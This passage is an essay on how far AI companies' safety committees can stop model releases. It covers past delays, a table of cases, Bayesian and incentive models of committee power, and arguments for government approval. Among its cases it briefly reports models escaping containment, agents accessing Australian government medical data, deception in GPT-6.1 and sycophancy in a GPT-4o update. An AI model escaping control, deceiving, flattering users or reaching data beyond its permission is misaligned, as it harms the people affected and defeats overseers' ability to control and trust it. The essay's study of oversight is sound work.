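Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. That is unusual, since both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape. The effect may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

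Of these measures, only the pause on general release concerns customers, while the 14-day wait covers one kind of internal use.

The pause on releases ends when the filters improve. That ties the delay to the problem it is meant to solve, but somebody has to judge when the filters are good enough. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for such decisions. If the chief executive can lift a pause alone, it lasts only as long as that person is willing to maintain it. Maintaining a pause may soon become harder because Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects this to put growing pressure on the company's unusual governance.

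### When OpenAI released anyway

Other releases went ahead without a delay. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o after safety staff had felt pressure to finish testing it in about a week. No safety committee could have objected, because the board formed its committee 15 days after the launch. Outsiders could not easily judge the tests, since OpenAI did not publish the system card until August.

In June 2024, OpenAI delayed a small trial of GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content. Its safety committee existed by then, but Altman was still a member, and OpenAI presented the delay as an ordinary product decision.

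A clearer failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company promised to treat behavior problems, including deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure.

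Deception was one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1, so the company seems to have kept that promise. This is to management's credit, and it suggests that a company can change its behavior after a bad experience without a committee forcing it to.

| Case | Who raised the concern | Who announced the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff, about rushed tests | OpenAI's management | Released on schedule |
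| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI's management | Released, then withdrawn |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, after its own tests | Anthropic | Limited to selected organizations |
| OpenAI training pause, September 2026 | A monitoring system and staff | OpenAI | Paused for up to four weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's head of safety | Version dropped; successor released in November |
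| Anthropic's measures, November 2026 | The chief executive | The chief executive | Training delayed; general releases paused |

Staff who test models raised the concern in most of the cases in the table. This mostly supports what Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter to the committee, that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". OpenAI dismissed Korbak and both colleagues within about a week of dropping GPT-6.1.

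### What the committee's chair has said

In November 2025, Zico Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever halted a release or required new safeguards, because its proceedings are confidential.

He later testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, which is the best public evidence that it does more than listen. OpenAI had released at least ten major models since the committee's reorganization in September 2024, so two requests suggest that it asks for delays only occasionally. The trial took place before September 2026, so neither request concerned GPT-6.1.

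However, outsiders can learn little about the committee's power from the two requests unless they know whether management already meant to wait. It would also help to know how long the delays lasted and whether OpenAI fixed the problems before release.

### Inferring power from decisions

A delay chosen by management is weak evidence that a committee could have forced one. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this more precise:

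Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the committee is powerful ÷ chance of it if the committee is powerless)

Suppose an observer thinks a committee is equally likely to be powerful or powerless, and management then announces a delay like GPT-6.1's. The observer thinks the chance of such a delay was 30% if the committee is powerful, because it might have pushed for one, and 20% if it is powerless, because managers sometimes delay models on their own. The odds that the committee is powerful rise from even to 3:2, so the observer should now be 60% confident that it is.

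Suppose the committee stops a launch that management still wants, and management obeys. The chance of this might be 5% with a powerful committee and 0.1% with a powerless one. If both kinds of committee seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that this one is powerful are now 50 to 1, or about 98%. These numbers are invented, but one open disagreement that the committee wins would be stronger evidence of its power than a long list of delays that everybody wanted.

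A committee that never votes no is even harder to interpret. It may be powerless, or management may know that it would refuse an unready model and so never propose one. In a simple version, management proposes an unready model if

(1 − r) × G > r × L

where r is the chance that the committee refuses, G is what management gains from an early release, and L is what a refusal costs it in wasted preparation and embarrassment. If G is $100 million and L is $50 million, management proposes the model whenever r is below two-thirds. The table shows what would happen to ten unready models.

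| Chance that the committee refuses an unready model | Proposed | Refused | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The useless committee and the strictest one both refuse nothing. The committee with the most refusals looks the toughest but still lets four unready models through, so an outsider who counts only refusals could rank the committees in the wrong order. The low rate of disagreement that bank risk committee chairs reported is ambiguous for the same reason.

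Management would sometimes misjudge a model and propose releasing it in good faith, so even a committee that management fears should occasionally refuse. A committee with no refusals over a very long period is probably weak. AI committees are too new for this test to work well, since a committee that would refuse a fifth of the models it reviews still has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of approving ten in a row.

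Companies also choose which delays to publicize. They have more reason to announce a delay that makes them look careful than to disclose that directors overruled the chief executive. A company that never gives a launch date can postpone a model for months without outsiders noticing. Committees have therefore probably played a larger part in delays, relative to management, than the public cases suggest.

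### Facts that would settle it

A few facts about each committee would separate these explanations much better than further announcements:

- how many proposed releases it reviewed, and how many it sent back or approved only with extra safeguards
- how many proposals management withdrew or changed after the committee began asking questions
- how often members dissented
- how many delays it imposed while management still wanted to release, how long they lasted, and whether management obeyed
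- how long before the planned launch it received the test results

If a committee never refused a release but many proposals were withdrawn, that would suggest management takes the committee seriously. A record with no refusals, changes or dissents would suggest that the committee has little influence, unless the proposals were already very good. To rule out the possibility that the proposals were good, an outsider would also need to know how often serious faults were discovered after release.

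The counts could mislead if a company tried to manipulate them. A committee might refuse a minor update to look independent, or management might propose a model it expected the committee to reject. Delays that management opposed are harder to fake, especially when an auditor can compare the minutes with the original launch plan.

Kolter's concern about confidentiality is reasonable but doesn't rule out publishing numbers. Members may speak more freely in private, and details of a flaw could help attackers. But the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee, whose discussions can move markets, names its dissenters on the day of a vote and publishes full transcripts about five years later. A safety committee could publish yearly totals after six months and leave out the models' names. With so few releases a year, people might guess which model a number referred to, but that seems a small drawback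 compared with the benefit of being able to tell whether the committee works.

When Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard favors publication, but so far outsiders can verify hardly anything the committee itself does.

### Whether a company should decide at all

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for dropping GPT-6.1 but called it "incredibly worrying" that the company was making the decision. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and after its agents accessed Australian government medical data, it apparently did not tell officials for weeks. It also had money at stake, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the news about GPT-6.1. Even if OpenAI keeps choosing well, rivals that are behind have a strong incentive to ignore safety concerns and catch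 up. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Jackson's main worry is about who may approve a release. A reader of the article replied that OpenAI made the model, so only OpenAI can decide not to release it. This is a fair defense of a company's right to refuse, but it does not address Jackson's worry. A drug company can abandon a drug whenever it likes, but it still needs the government's permission to sell one. AI companies could work under the same arrangement, with either the company or the government able to stop a release.

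A better objection is that the government may be less careful than the company. Condon reported that days before OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1, President Trump told reporters the US would not be "putting on brakes". Officials could also approve models for political reasons, or lack the staff to understand them. If the company keeps the right to refuse a release, a careless agency's approval does not by itself release the model, but the company may become less careful because it expects the agency to catch its mistakes.

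Suppose a company stops 60% of its unready models, and a new agency would stop half of the rest. Together they stop 60% + (0.5 × 40%) = 80%. If the company relaxes and stops only 30%, the total is 30% + (0.5 × 70%) = 65%, still slightly above the original 60%. The total falls below 60% only if the company stops fewer than 20% itself. The agency would also delay some good models needlessly, and if it is slow, those delays could last months.

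Jackson's case is therefore a stronger argument for adding an outside decision than for replacing the company's own. Some people in the industry accept part of it. In November, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. Under such a law, a safety committee would still have to decide whether a model was ready to show the government, and would probably find it easier to say no if an examiner were going to ask the same questions.
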